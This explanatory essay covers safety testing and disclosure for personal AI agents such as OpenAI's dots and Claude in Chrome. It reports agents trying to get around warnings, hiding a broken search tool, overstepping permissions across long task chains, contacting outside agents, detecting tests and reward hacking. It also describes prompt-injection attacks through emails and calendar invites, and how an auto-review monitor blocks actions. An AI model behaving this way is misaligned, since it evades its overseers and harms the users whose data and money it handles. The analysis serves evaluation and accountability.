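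The difficulty of reproducing an attack justifies some confidence, because a criminal who wants to rob thousands of people by email needs a trick that works repeatedly. That difficulty gives less protection to a company director or a journalist, because an attacker might prepare for weeks and try many times to reach that one person.

The condition about permissive instructions is less reassuring, because someone who buys an assistant to work overnight has an obvious reason to tell it to handle everything without asking. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks worked or how many vulnerabilities remained, so readers must largely trust its judgment of the remaining risk.

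### How dots behaved without an attacker

The table gives the main results of tests where the risk came from the model's own behaviour. The first two are for Astra, mostly with the simulated time budgets, and the rest are for the dots harness.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A warning prohibits an action | Trying to get around the warning | 15.0–17.4% |
| The search tool is broken | Not admitting this in the final answer | 1.6–3.3% |
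| Difficult workplace tasks | Severe misalignment | 0.84% |
| The scope or permission changes during a task | Not adapting correctly | 8.2% (4 of 49) |
| Seven tasks in a row | A moderate scope violation | 8.6% |
| Twelve tasks in a row | A moderate scope violation | 19.7% |
| Misleading hints about what to do next | Acting on them without checking, or beyond the user's authorisation | 0% (0 of 151) |

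**Warnings.** Astra kept trying in 17.2 percent of tests with a four-minute budget and 15.0 percent with a year, so a longer budget did not make this worse. OpenAI cautions against reading the small fall as an improvement, because the model spent less simulated time on its tasks when it had a year and may have tried less. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI notes that the test mostly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out other controls that would plausibly stop many of the attempts.

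Astra did much better when a separate program, which OpenAI calls auto-review, blocked the action. Auto-review is a second model that judges certain commands before they run, blocks those it considers unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Astra completed no prohibited actions in the tests with auto-review, at any time budget. Enforcing an important rule in software therefore appears safer than writing it in a warning and relying on the agent to obey.

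Auto-review can make mistakes too. To measure them, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence where the user approved it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including destructive actions and financial commitments. The reviewer generally caught them, but did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked them, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every bad action.

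The **broken search** test measures honesty. The model gets a question that normally requires a search, finds that the search tool doesn't work, and should say so in its answer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do this 77.8 percent of the time. Astra failed 1.6 percent of the time at its maximum reasoning setting and about 3 percent with most of the time budgets.

**Workplace tasks.** The 0.84 percent rate comes from cases OpenAI picked in which misalignment was more likely, so the everyday rate should be lower. The appendix gives no way to work out how much lower. If the everyday rate were 0.84 percent, or about one in 119, a dot doing ten jobs a day would do something seriously wrong about every 12 days.

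The same model did slightly worse in the Codex harness. But dots also had stricter confirmation rules, and their harness gave those rules higher priority, so the difference doesn't show that the dots harness itself is safer.

The effect of such rules is clearer in another test, in which Astra could find an online message board where other agents had left improper requests. Outside the dots harness, Astra tried to communicate with those agents in 27 percent of the runs in which it found the board, though it never carried out the specified unauthorised action. In the dots harness, whose rules restrict contact with outside agents unless the user explicitly asks for it, Astra never engaged with the board.

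### Changing permissions and long chains of work

The limits on a dot's work may change while it is working. This problem barely exists with chatbots, and OpenAI wrote two new tests for it.

In the first, something changed partway through a task. For example, the user might withdraw a permission, and the dot then had to stop the actions that permission covered. Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes (91.8 percent). With so few episodes, the true pass rate on such tasks could be from about 81 to 97 percent.

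The agents passed all 17 episodes in which the permission changed explicitly. In the four episodes they failed, OpenAI found some ambiguity in the limits. That is encouraging, but 17 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16 percent, and a subscriber who tells a dot to stop paying a supplier would want better evidence.

In the second, harder test, a dot received an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final one, all in the same workspace. The limits often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe breaches. The share of runs with a moderate violation rose from 8.6 percent with five intervening tasks to 19.7 percent with ten.

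Some increase is inevitable, because more tasks mean more chances for a violation. If every task had the same independent probability of a violation, a rate of 8.6 percent over seven tasks would mean about 1.3 percent per task, and about 14 percent over twelve. The observed rate over twelve was higher. Dots may become more likely to overstep as they collect more information from unrelated jobs, though the difference could be chance if there were few runs.

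OpenAI says a reasonable user might not strongly object to a moderate violation, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document. That seems right when the information is a meeting time, but many users would object if the agent put a diagnosis from their health records into a draft to their employer.

A real dot may run for months and handle hundreds of tasks, but the longest chain in this test had twelve. The appendix therefore doesn't show whether the violation rate keeps rising or levels off beyond that point. A second setting that guides how much the model reasons improved results in the twelve-task chains but not in shorter ones, so OpenAI has at least one way to reduce the problem.

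### From the tests to everyday use

OpenAI deliberately made several of these tests difficult, which helps expose faults but makes the results less useful for predicting how often subscribers will encounter those faults. The 19.7 percent rate does not mean that a fifth of subscribers' dots will overstep. Zero failures in 151 tasks with misleading hints is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2 percent on similar tasks, and real hints may mislead in ways the designers did not anticipate.

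The data from OpenAI's employees are limited in a different way, because staff at an AI company probably use dots largely for software and office work. A subscriber may ask a dot to deal with a landlord, a custody schedule or an elderly parent's prescriptions. A reviewer that rarely blocks an engineer's legitimate requests might block legitimate requests of this kind more often, or miss a harmful action in a setting it has seldom encountered.

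Astra can also sometimes detect that it is being tested. When OpenAI used employees' coding tasks to simulate what newer models would do, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83 percent of cases, compared with 0.75 percent in the original records, which came from several models. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to stress that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting, a caution that also applies to dots.

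The appendix also leaves out some of the most ordinary risks. OpenAI gives no figure for how often a dot books the wrong night or misreads a bill, although such mistakes will probably affect more subscribers than prompt injection will.

### What had changed by December

When OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December, it said it had continued to test and improve the protections. It referred readers to a dots system card for details but gave no new test results in the post.

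The product had changed a good deal since September, and Astra was no longer the only model behind it. With the user's approval, a dot could fill in a login saved in the password manager 1Password and pay for purchases. OpenAI was also preparing to give each dot its own email address, useful for forwarding a quote or arranging a meeting. The address would also let attackers write to the dot directly, unless OpenAI restricted who could reach it.

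OpenAI had adjusted when dots ask for permission, which is the change that matters most for the September results. Many of those results, including the fixes for problems that red-teamers found, depend on the confirmation rules. Asking fewer unnecessary questions may make dots safer, because people who get too many tend to approve them without reading. But only repeating the red-team scenarios under the new rules would show whether the fixes still work.

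### Reports on other agents

OpenAI's earlier agents had their own system cards. The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, describes ChatGPT agent as a new model in the same family as o3, whereas dots reused a model that already had a card. OpenAI built on the controls from Operator's research preview and added safeguards for new risks, including "broader user reach" and the agent's access to a terminal, a tool for running commands on a computer. OpenAI therefore treated a larger audience as a reason for more protection, which fits the case for starting with a small one. It also treated the launch as High for biology and chemistry.

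The full card for ChatGPT agent also covers factual accuracy, which the dots appendix does not. OpenAI tested the agent on 4,000 fact-seeking questions and on public facts about people, counting both correct and incorrect answers. It compared the agent with a version of o3 that could browse the web, because the agent always had a browser and would have had an unfair advantage over a model without one. The dots appendix covers long-running work better.

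Anthropic, Google and Meta described similar safeguards when they introduced their personal agents. Duet and Spark restrict moving money more than dots does, which can complete a purchase once the user approves it. The second agent in Muse does much the same job as auto-review.

Subscribers can learn from descriptions like these what an agent is supposed to do, but not how often its safeguards fail. A fair comparison of the four products would have to test each one with the same attacks and tasks, with its safeguards switched on.

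### The report that OpenAI did not publish

The tests above cover only some of the protections around dots. OpenAI also monitors its most capable models in most of the settings where they work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents this monitoring as part of a system of overlapping safeguards. OpenAI has extended the monitoring to dots.

The part of the appendix on safeguards summarizes a longer internal document, the Safeguards Report. OpenAI omits some details from the public version, such as information that attackers could use. The internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the decision by OpenAI's leadership that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

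OpenAI has a good reason not to publish instructions for an attack that still works. That reason doesn't cover the number of unfixed vulnerabilities or the worst harm that red-teamers achieved, since neither would help an attacker much. Without this information, outsiders can't judge whether the people who approved the launch were cautious or optimistic.

An auditor with access to the full report could compare it with the public summary. CityNews reported that OpenAI and five other AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on the afternoon of the dots launch, agreeing to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether their internal controls work. Dots went on sale before an auditor could have started.

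## What subscribers are told before they use an agent

Most people who connect an inbox to a dot will never read its safety report. They are more likely to see a notice, a much shorter text they may come across while deciding what to allow, for example on a setup screen, in a help article or in an approval request. A useful notice explains what the agent can read and what it can do without asking.

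### The notices in use

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed warnings, starting with those for its Claude in Chrome pilot. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* recommended that users start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones. Willison, though sceptical of browser-agent extensions, gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of the announcement and its support article to security risks.

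The current help page still warns that "the risk is not zero". Anthropic now also advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data and on sites with other people's personal information. It suggests using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude now asks for permission to open them.

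This advice is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic promotes the product. Its staff used early versions to draft email replies and process expense reports. When the extension became generally available, Anthropic promoted it for use on internal dashboards and vendor portals through the subscriber's existing logins. Nearly every inbox contains other people's personal information, and many internal dashboards contain sensitive company data, so a subscriber who took the help page literally would have to avoid many of the extension's intended uses.

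The help page is also inconsistent about sensitive information. In one list, Claude asks for confirmation before entering it, and in another, Claude is prohibited from entering it.

The wording also changes over time. On 31 October 2026, Anthropic still told readers that Claude could not filter sensitive content out of its screenshots. Anthropic later removed that sentence and added that it can keep a copy of the latest screenshot when its automatic check reviews an action. Neither version of the page includes both facts, though both matter to someone with a bank statement open in the same tab.

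Google gave a more general warning on its page of Ultra benefits in May 2026, saying that experimental features "won't always get it right" and might give inaccurate or inappropriate responses. That warning suits a chatbot better than an agent that books hotels. The page had a separate warning for the AI tools in Google Earth, but the entry for auto browse listed only its uses and who could get it.

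Auto browse users get more specific information once a task is under way. Captain reported at the launch that users had to approve sign-ins, form-filling and purchases, and could watch the agent work and take over at any time. He still decided against using it for financial accounts or large purchases, partly because researchers had recently influenced Gemini through hidden instructions in calendar invitations. Google says it has fixed that flaw.

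On the help page for ChatGPT agent, the older product, OpenAI warns that signing the agent into websites or enabling apps can expose emails, files and account settings, and mentions prompt injection. Information about dots is spread over several places. *ChatGPT*, OpenAI's index of help articles, lists an FAQ on what a dot can access and when it needs approval, among dozens of articles on other subjects. The dots Privacy Center brings the privacy choices together, but it came 64 days after the first Pro subscribers could connect their accounts.

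Subscribers can tell from Duet's "research preview" label and its waitlist that the product is unfinished. They learn more from its fixed limits, because a subscriber who knows that Duet will not transfer money between accounts can rule out one kind of loss. Muse subscribers may get a warning in the middle of a task, when the monitoring agent makes Muse ask for permission.

Some outside advice is stricter. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would not give Muse or dots access to his email, banking details or health records. He believes technology firms rushed such agents to market without enough security.

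### What users learn from the controls

People can learn more from a control than from a help page, because they see the control when they have a decision to make. Anthropic offers three permission modes for Claude in Chrome. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. In "Automatically approve", the default in the newer version of the side panel, Claude screens its own actions and stops only for some. In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions automatically.

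The modes' names make the choice fairly clear, but Anthropic notes that automatic approval uses more of the subscriber's allowance than the other two modes. A subscriber who is low on allowance and tired of prompts therefore has a reason to choose the least safe mode instead.

ChatGPT users can set permissions for individual apps. OpenAI warns that the "Allow all actions" setting carries elevated risk, and does not include that setting in the standard account-wide menu. Subscribers generally have to turn it on for one app at a time, which at least makes them consider what each app contains.

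The most specific notice covers purchases. Before a dot pays with ChatGPT Wallet, the subscriber sees the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment, for instance with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the Malay edition of its release notes, adds that approval alone does not confirm an order, so someone who approves a train ticket and then closes the app may not have a confirmed booking.

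xAI's agent, Grok Bot, shows how a prompt can explain the consequences of an action. Most of its actions run without asking, but when it does ask, the user sees the proposed operation and its inputs, sometimes with a warning such as "This can't be undone", according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*. Requests from work that started without the user expire after about ten minutes. That should prevent people from waking up to a long list of overnight requests and approving them all, though it may also leave urgent jobs unfinished.

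A dot's background research uses read-only tools, so its owner can be confident that this stage sends no messages, but the restriction doesn't show what the dot has read. The activity view that OpenAI added in December shows what a dot is working on, what it is watching for and its recent results, and it lets the owner delete tasks. This helps the owner catch a job that has gone on too long, but it can't undo an email the dot has already sent.

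Subscribers could easily miss some other limits:

- A dot's owner can ask it not to use a piece of information but cannot delete a single memory. Engadget reports that clearing what a dot has retained means deleting the whole dot, and that chats, files and memories saved separately in ChatGPT remain even then.
- Claude's side panel sessions are saved to the subscriber's history and can be reopened on their other devices, which may include a tablet that the family shares.
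- A hospital can turn on Claude in Chrome for its staff, but Anthropic's agreement with the hospital on protecting patient data does not cover the extension. A nurse might reasonably assume the opposite.

### Research on warnings

Experiments on other software suggest that people heed a warning much more often if it interrupts them. In the 2008 study *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 participants, 97 percent of whom fell for at least one. Of those who then saw an active warning, which blocked the fake website until they made a choice, 79 percent heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning, which did not force a choice. A help article is even more passive, because subscribers have to look for it.

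Warnings can also work outside the laboratory. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33 percent of warnings about a site's encryption in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome. The browsers' users may have differed, but such a large gap suggests that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it.

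For *Android Permissions*, published in 2012, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation. In each group, 17 percent of people paid attention to the list, and 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Connecting an inbox to an agent is similar, because the user agrees once to a long series of later actions. People may pay more attention to that request, though, because they know their email is private.

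People may also object later to something they agreed to at the start. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones. Afterwards, at least 80 percent of the participants said they would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

Asking about every action would address that problem, but people stop noticing prompts they see often. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply when participants saw the same warning a second time. Warnings that changed appearance held attention better. In a later three-week field experiment, the same group found that people ignored permission warnings on their phones more often over time, though the increase was smaller when the warnings varied.

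The best data on agents come from programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analyzes how people use its agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That works well for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but less well for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

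Anthropic also reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are bad, a user who approves them all will be right 99.5 percent of the time, and checking each one for five seconds would take 83 minutes. Approving by habit is understandable, but it gives almost no protection.

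With automatic screening, people have fewer prompts to read, but they also see less of what the agent is doing. The prompts help only if the screening picks out the right actions.

### What a subscriber can accept

Developers rely on the subscriber's consent when they assign responsibility. Anthropic, for example, holds users responsible for what Claude does in the browser. Organisations repeat this to their own members. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* (2026) tells people at the university that they are responsible for anything Claude does on their behalf, and advises them to check the results of scheduled tasks after each run.

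There is a reasonable case for letting subscribers decide whether to accept the risk. Adults often take risks with their own money and data, and a subscriber who has read a clear warning can decide that the time saved is worth it. The case is weaker if the subscriber never saw the warning, or if it gave no indication of how often things go wrong. Anthropic's help page gives an attack success rate, but few readers could use it to estimate the risk to their own inbox.

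Even a fully informed subscriber can accept a risk only for themselves. An inbox might contain a sister's account of her debts, a tenant's bank details and a colleague's complaint about their manager. None of these people chose the agent, and they probably don't know that it reads their messages. A cap on the number of users therefore only loosely limits the number of people at risk. If each of the 1,000 people in the Claude in Chrome pilot had mail from 150 others (an invented figure), up to 150,000 people would have been exposed to some risk they had not accepted.

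Anyone who sends an email already takes the chance that the recipient will forward it or let an assistant read it, and email providers have long scanned messages for spam, so some reading by software is justified. But an agent that can both read and send email creates a risk the tenant had no reason to expect. A line of white text in another email could lead the agent to send the tenant's bank details to a stranger. A human assistant would not do this because of such a line, and a spam filter cannot send the details anywhere.

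European data protection law generally exempts people who handle personal data for purely private purposes, such as sorting family email, but not the companies that provide them with the means to do it. The sister may therefore have rights against the developer, though she can hardly use them if she doesn't know that an agent is involved.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem by advising subscribers not to use Claude on sites with other people's information, but those people get no notice themselves and must rely on the subscriber to protect them. OpenAI's plans for dots could make the problem better or worse. If a dot had its own email address, everyone in a conversation could see it among the recipients when its owner copied it in. OpenAI also wants dots to take notes in meetings and answer their owner's questions privately while others are talking. The other people in the meeting would need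 a notice too.

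## What should be disclosed at each stage

Most subscribers see only a notice, so they depend on researchers, journalists and corporate buyers to read the full safety report and point out problems. Two teams of academics, one looking specifically at agents, found large gaps in what developers publish for these readers.

### What developers publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The team screened 95 candidates and recorded 45 facts about each agent they kept, mostly from public documents, websites and demonstrations. A second author checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but the team received substantive comments on only four agents.

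Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents the team found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 it found nothing about testing by outsiders. Eight of the 45 facts recorded for each agent concerned safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries.

A missing report doesn't prove that a developer skipped the tests, because Staufer and colleagues could see only what was public. The counts are also a little uncertain, since University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives five agents with published security incidents or concerns, while the paper gives eight. A bigger limit is that the researchers left out "limited pre-releases", so their figures cover agents that were already public and provide little evidence about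 the first stage of a launch.

The other audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers companies and their main models. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item adequately disclosed. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

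The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. But 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the fall was a real decline in transparency. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still covered this edition in October 2026 and included the same caveat.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their model could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested its risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue.

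OpenAI earned that point for o3, although deep research had already run on an early version of o3 for 23 days without a system card. An index that scores one main model per company can miss a gap like this.

### What a report on an agent should contain

The facts and indicators in the two indexes also work as a list of what to publish. Neither team designed its list for a staged launch, so some of the details below are inferences from the launches of dots, deep research and Claude in Chrome.

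The first item is **the exact product tested**. Staufer and colleagues want developers to publish system cards for agents because an agent's riskiest behaviour depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. They warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. A report should therefore identify the model version, the tools, the approval rules, the active safeguards and the date of the tests. Including the date is an inference from dots, whose approval rules changed within about nine weeks of launch.

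**Failure rates** come next. Wan and colleagues gave companies a point for publishing how well their safeguards work, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. Only IBM earned another point for releasing the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the risk tests. The case for also reporting sample sizes and uncertainty is inferred from the rule of three, since a failure rate of zero means little without them.

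A developer that discloses an attack success rate should also disclose the number of attempts it covers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which prompt injection compromised one of Nvidia's open models 94.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, each one would have succeeded about 17 percent of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁵ ≈ 0.94), so Nvidia could report the same weakness as either 17 percent or 94.3 percent.

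The argument for publishing **known, unfixed weaknesses** is an inference from the dots launch, where OpenAI disclosed that some vulnerabilities remained but not how many. A useful disclosure would give their number, the worst result testers achieved and any setting that makes an attack easier. A subscriber who learns that the remaining attacks need approvals switched off can leave approvals on. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities, but developers don't necessarily publish what they learn from these programmes.

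Readers also need to know **which outside parties tested the agent**. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the parties they hired to evaluate risks. But "tested by an outside firm" could mean two days with a chat window or two months with the safeguards' source code. This suggests that companies should also publish the testers' access, time and computing budget. For example, testing GPT-5.5 on a small computing budget would have underestimated its hacking ability.

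**Incidents in the previous stage** matter more in a staged launch than in an ordinary one, because a main reason for having stages is to find failures early. Wan and colleagues have indicators for security incidents and misuse. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and rated the leaders' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate and everyone else's as limited. It found that companies report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users. This suggests that each new stage should begin with a count of incidents from the last one, along with the number of sessions. The number of sessions matters because five wrong payments in 1,000 sessions would be alarming, while five in 10 million might be fewer than a human assistant would make.

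Seven companies in the transparency index disclosed their release stages, and seven disclosed risk thresholds. Google describes starting with internal testing, then releasing to trusted testers, and then to a small share of users, "for example, Gemini Ultra users first". It promises to keep testing its safeguards before expanding, but the passage gives no figure that the tests must reach. Combining stages with thresholds suggests that companies should publish a numerical **condition for widening access** before each stage begins. This is an inference, mainly from the lack of such a target for Claude in Chrome.

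The last item is **who made the decision**. Wan and colleagues have an indicator for whether an internal or external body reviews the main issues before deployment. For a staged launch, the report could add the role of the person who approved each step and whether that person followed the reviewers' advice. This addition is also an inference. It would matter most when a developer widens access before meeting its own condition, because someone would have to take responsibility for the exception.

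### Four objections, and how strong they are

Some details help attackers, such as the exact wording of an attack that still works. But most of the items above don't require such details, and companies already publish some security information safely. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level weakens security little, if at all.

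If a report reveals that three attacks still work, criminals learn that it is worth searching for them. They probably assume so already, given how often researchers break agents, whereas users have no way to guess which settings are dangerous. If a fix is close, the developer could delay publishing this finding by a few weeks, but should then publish it even if the fix fails.

Reports also take time to write. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy. Companies that did take part had four weeks to answer 100 indicators, with up to two more weeks on request, and had to collect information from several internal teams. A month is a long delay for a product that may change every week. But most of that work concerned topics such as training data and energy use, and a single page of test results that the developer already has should take days. If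 the results don't exist yet, the delay comes from the testing, which the developer needed to do anyway.

The objection that developers choose flattering tests is the most serious, because more disclosure can make the problem worse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reasons to disclose selectively, and warns of "safetywashing", where a company looks safer by reporting measures that do little for safety. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI tests, raises the same concern about its own scores. A developer could present a complete report as proof of good testing, even though the score measures only how fully the developer documented the tests.

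Gray Swan's results show how much the choice of test matters. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time within 15 attacks. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 percent, against 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison between the two tests is loose because the Google models differ. Still, a company that can choose both the test and the model could publish impressive results without misreporting any of them.

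Independent tests that use the same attacks for every developer are the best answer to this. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its results cover models, and a subscriber's agent may have other tools and extra safeguards, so somebody would have to run similar tests on the finished products.

A final complaint is that few people read these reports, and the transparency index offers some support for it. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information. Consumers put less pressure on developers to publish.

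A report can protect people who never read it, because a researcher may find an error in a test and a newspaper may cover it. Software may also make the reports easier to use. When the index team had an AI agent search for company disclosures, it found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. People found information that the agent had missed on eight, and they had to discard the agent's irrelevant results. A similar tool could compare two agents' reports for a subscriber if both developers published the same kinds of facts.

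### Annexes, auditors and change logs

A developer can put details that are too dangerous to publish in a confidential annex for a regulator or an auditor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly proposes a high-level public report for models that companies use only internally, with redactions where even a general description would reveal too much. It leaves open exactly which facts should go to regulators and which to the public.

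The danger is that companies put more in the annex and less in the public report. Partnership on AI says voluntary commitments and recent laws are moving towards private disclosure, which it argues cannot create public trust by itself. A partial remedy would be to list the annex's contents in the public report, for instance "three attack methods, with instructions for repeating them", so that readers know what has been withheld.

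An outside auditor could check that the public page matches the annex and that the developer counted its incidents honestly. This would help with selective reporting only if the auditor also asks which tests the developer ran but did not report. An auditor who only checks for the required headings would repeat the mistake that *Evaluation Cards* warns about.

Dated change logs take less work to introduce, because all 13 companies in the transparency index already published one for their main model. Six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for numbering versions, which can make it hard to tell which version a change or a test refers to. For an agent, the log should cover the harness and the approval rules as well as the model, and mark which test results each change has made out of date. Earlier versions of the disclosure page should stay online so that readers can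 spot a warning that was removed without notice.

### A full report first, or a short one that grows

One position is that a developer should publish a full report before anyone outside the company uses the agent. This gives the first subscribers the same protection as later ones. Outsiders can also look for errors before any damage occurs, and the developer can't postpone the awkward parts indefinitely.

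Preparing disclosures takes time, and for an agent that changes as much as Claude in Chrome did, some of the work would soon be out of date. A strict disclosure rule could also lead developers to test agents internally for longer, and the public would learn even less about them during that time.

The other position is that the developer should start with a short report and add to it as access grows. This lets the developer launch sooner and write about failures that real users have encountered. But the first users have less evidence to rely on, and a busy company may never write the longer version. A short report can also contain almost no information, like the paragraph OpenAI added to its deep research announcement.

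The growing report seems better for a new agent built on a model that already has a full safety report, as long as two rules apply. The short version released on the first day must cover all the items above, even if some entries are only a line long, and the developer must publish the next version before opening the next stage. The second rule gives a developer that wants more customers a reason to finish the report.

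If a new model may be close to a dangerous level of capability, the developer should publish the full report before launch, because limiting the launch to a small audience does little to prevent misuse. California already requires a report by launch day for the largest new models, so a developer there would usually lose little by publishing the full report first.

### One page at three stages

Suppose a company launches Courier, an invented agent that sorts a subscriber's email and drafts replies. The company opens it first to 1,000 subscribers, then to all 2 million paying users, and then to everyone, 50 million people in total. The model it runs on already has a safety report. The table shows the disclosure page at each stage. The counts are made up, and the ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from them.

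| | 1,000 subscribers | All paying users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tested | Version 1.0, 2 March. Asks before sending any email | Version 1.3, 20 May. Can send to known contacts without asking | Version 1.5, 1 October. Same abilities |
| Successful email attacks | 12 of 3,000, or 0.4% (0.2–0.7%) | 3 of 6,000, or 0.05% (0.01–0.15%) | 4 of 20,000, or 0.02% (0.005–0.05%) |
| Ordinary tasks done wrongly | 30 of 2,000, or 1.5% (1.0–2.1%) | 40 of 4,000, or 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 55 of 5,000, or 1.1% (0.8–1.4%), now including tasks written by novices |
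| Unfixed weaknesses | Three. The worst forwards a private email if the user approves without reading | One, which needs a hijacked contact's account | The same one, with a date for the fix |
| Outside testers | One security firm, two weeks, the finished product | The same firm and a university team, four weeks, with the safeguards' code | Also an auditor, who checks the incident count against company records |
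| Serious incidents so far | None among 200 employees | One in 40,000 sessions, now fixed | 24 in 80 million sessions |
| Condition for the next stage | Upper end of the attack range below 0.2%, and a tested fix for every serious incident | Upper end below 0.1%, and under one serious incident per million sessions | New tests before any important new ability |
| Decision | Head of product, on the safety committee's advice | The same | Chief executive, after the audit |

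The first page is enough for a subscriber to decide whether to join. Its most worrying figure is the 0.4 percent attack success rate, or about one attack in 250. A lawyer with confidential client email might reasonably wait, and she can see from the published condition what has to improve before the company admits more people.

By the second stage, the company has an incident to report, in which Courier attached a medical letter to a message for a subscriber's client. This happened once in 40,000 sessions. At that rate, 2 million people running 40 sessions each would produce about 2,000 similar cases in 80 million sessions. But a single incident is weak evidence about the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from one in 7,000 sessions to one in 1.6 million. The company therefore makes Courier ask before it attaches any file, and the outside testers confirm that the fix works.

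The first subscribers never had the feature that sends email without approval, so the 40,000 sessions provide no evidence about it. The company should state this on the page. A careful company would also test the feature with 1,000 of the new users before giving it to the other 2 million, even though Courier as a whole has met its condition.

The third page adds the audit, tests with novices and a much larger record of use. If the rate of 24 serious incidents in 80 million sessions stays the same, 50 million people with 40 sessions each would have about 600 serious incidents. That is probably an undercount, since the rate includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The company may decide that 600 is acceptable for a service that saves so many people time, but someone whose medical letter could be involved in one may disagree and can use these figures to argue about it before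 the launch.
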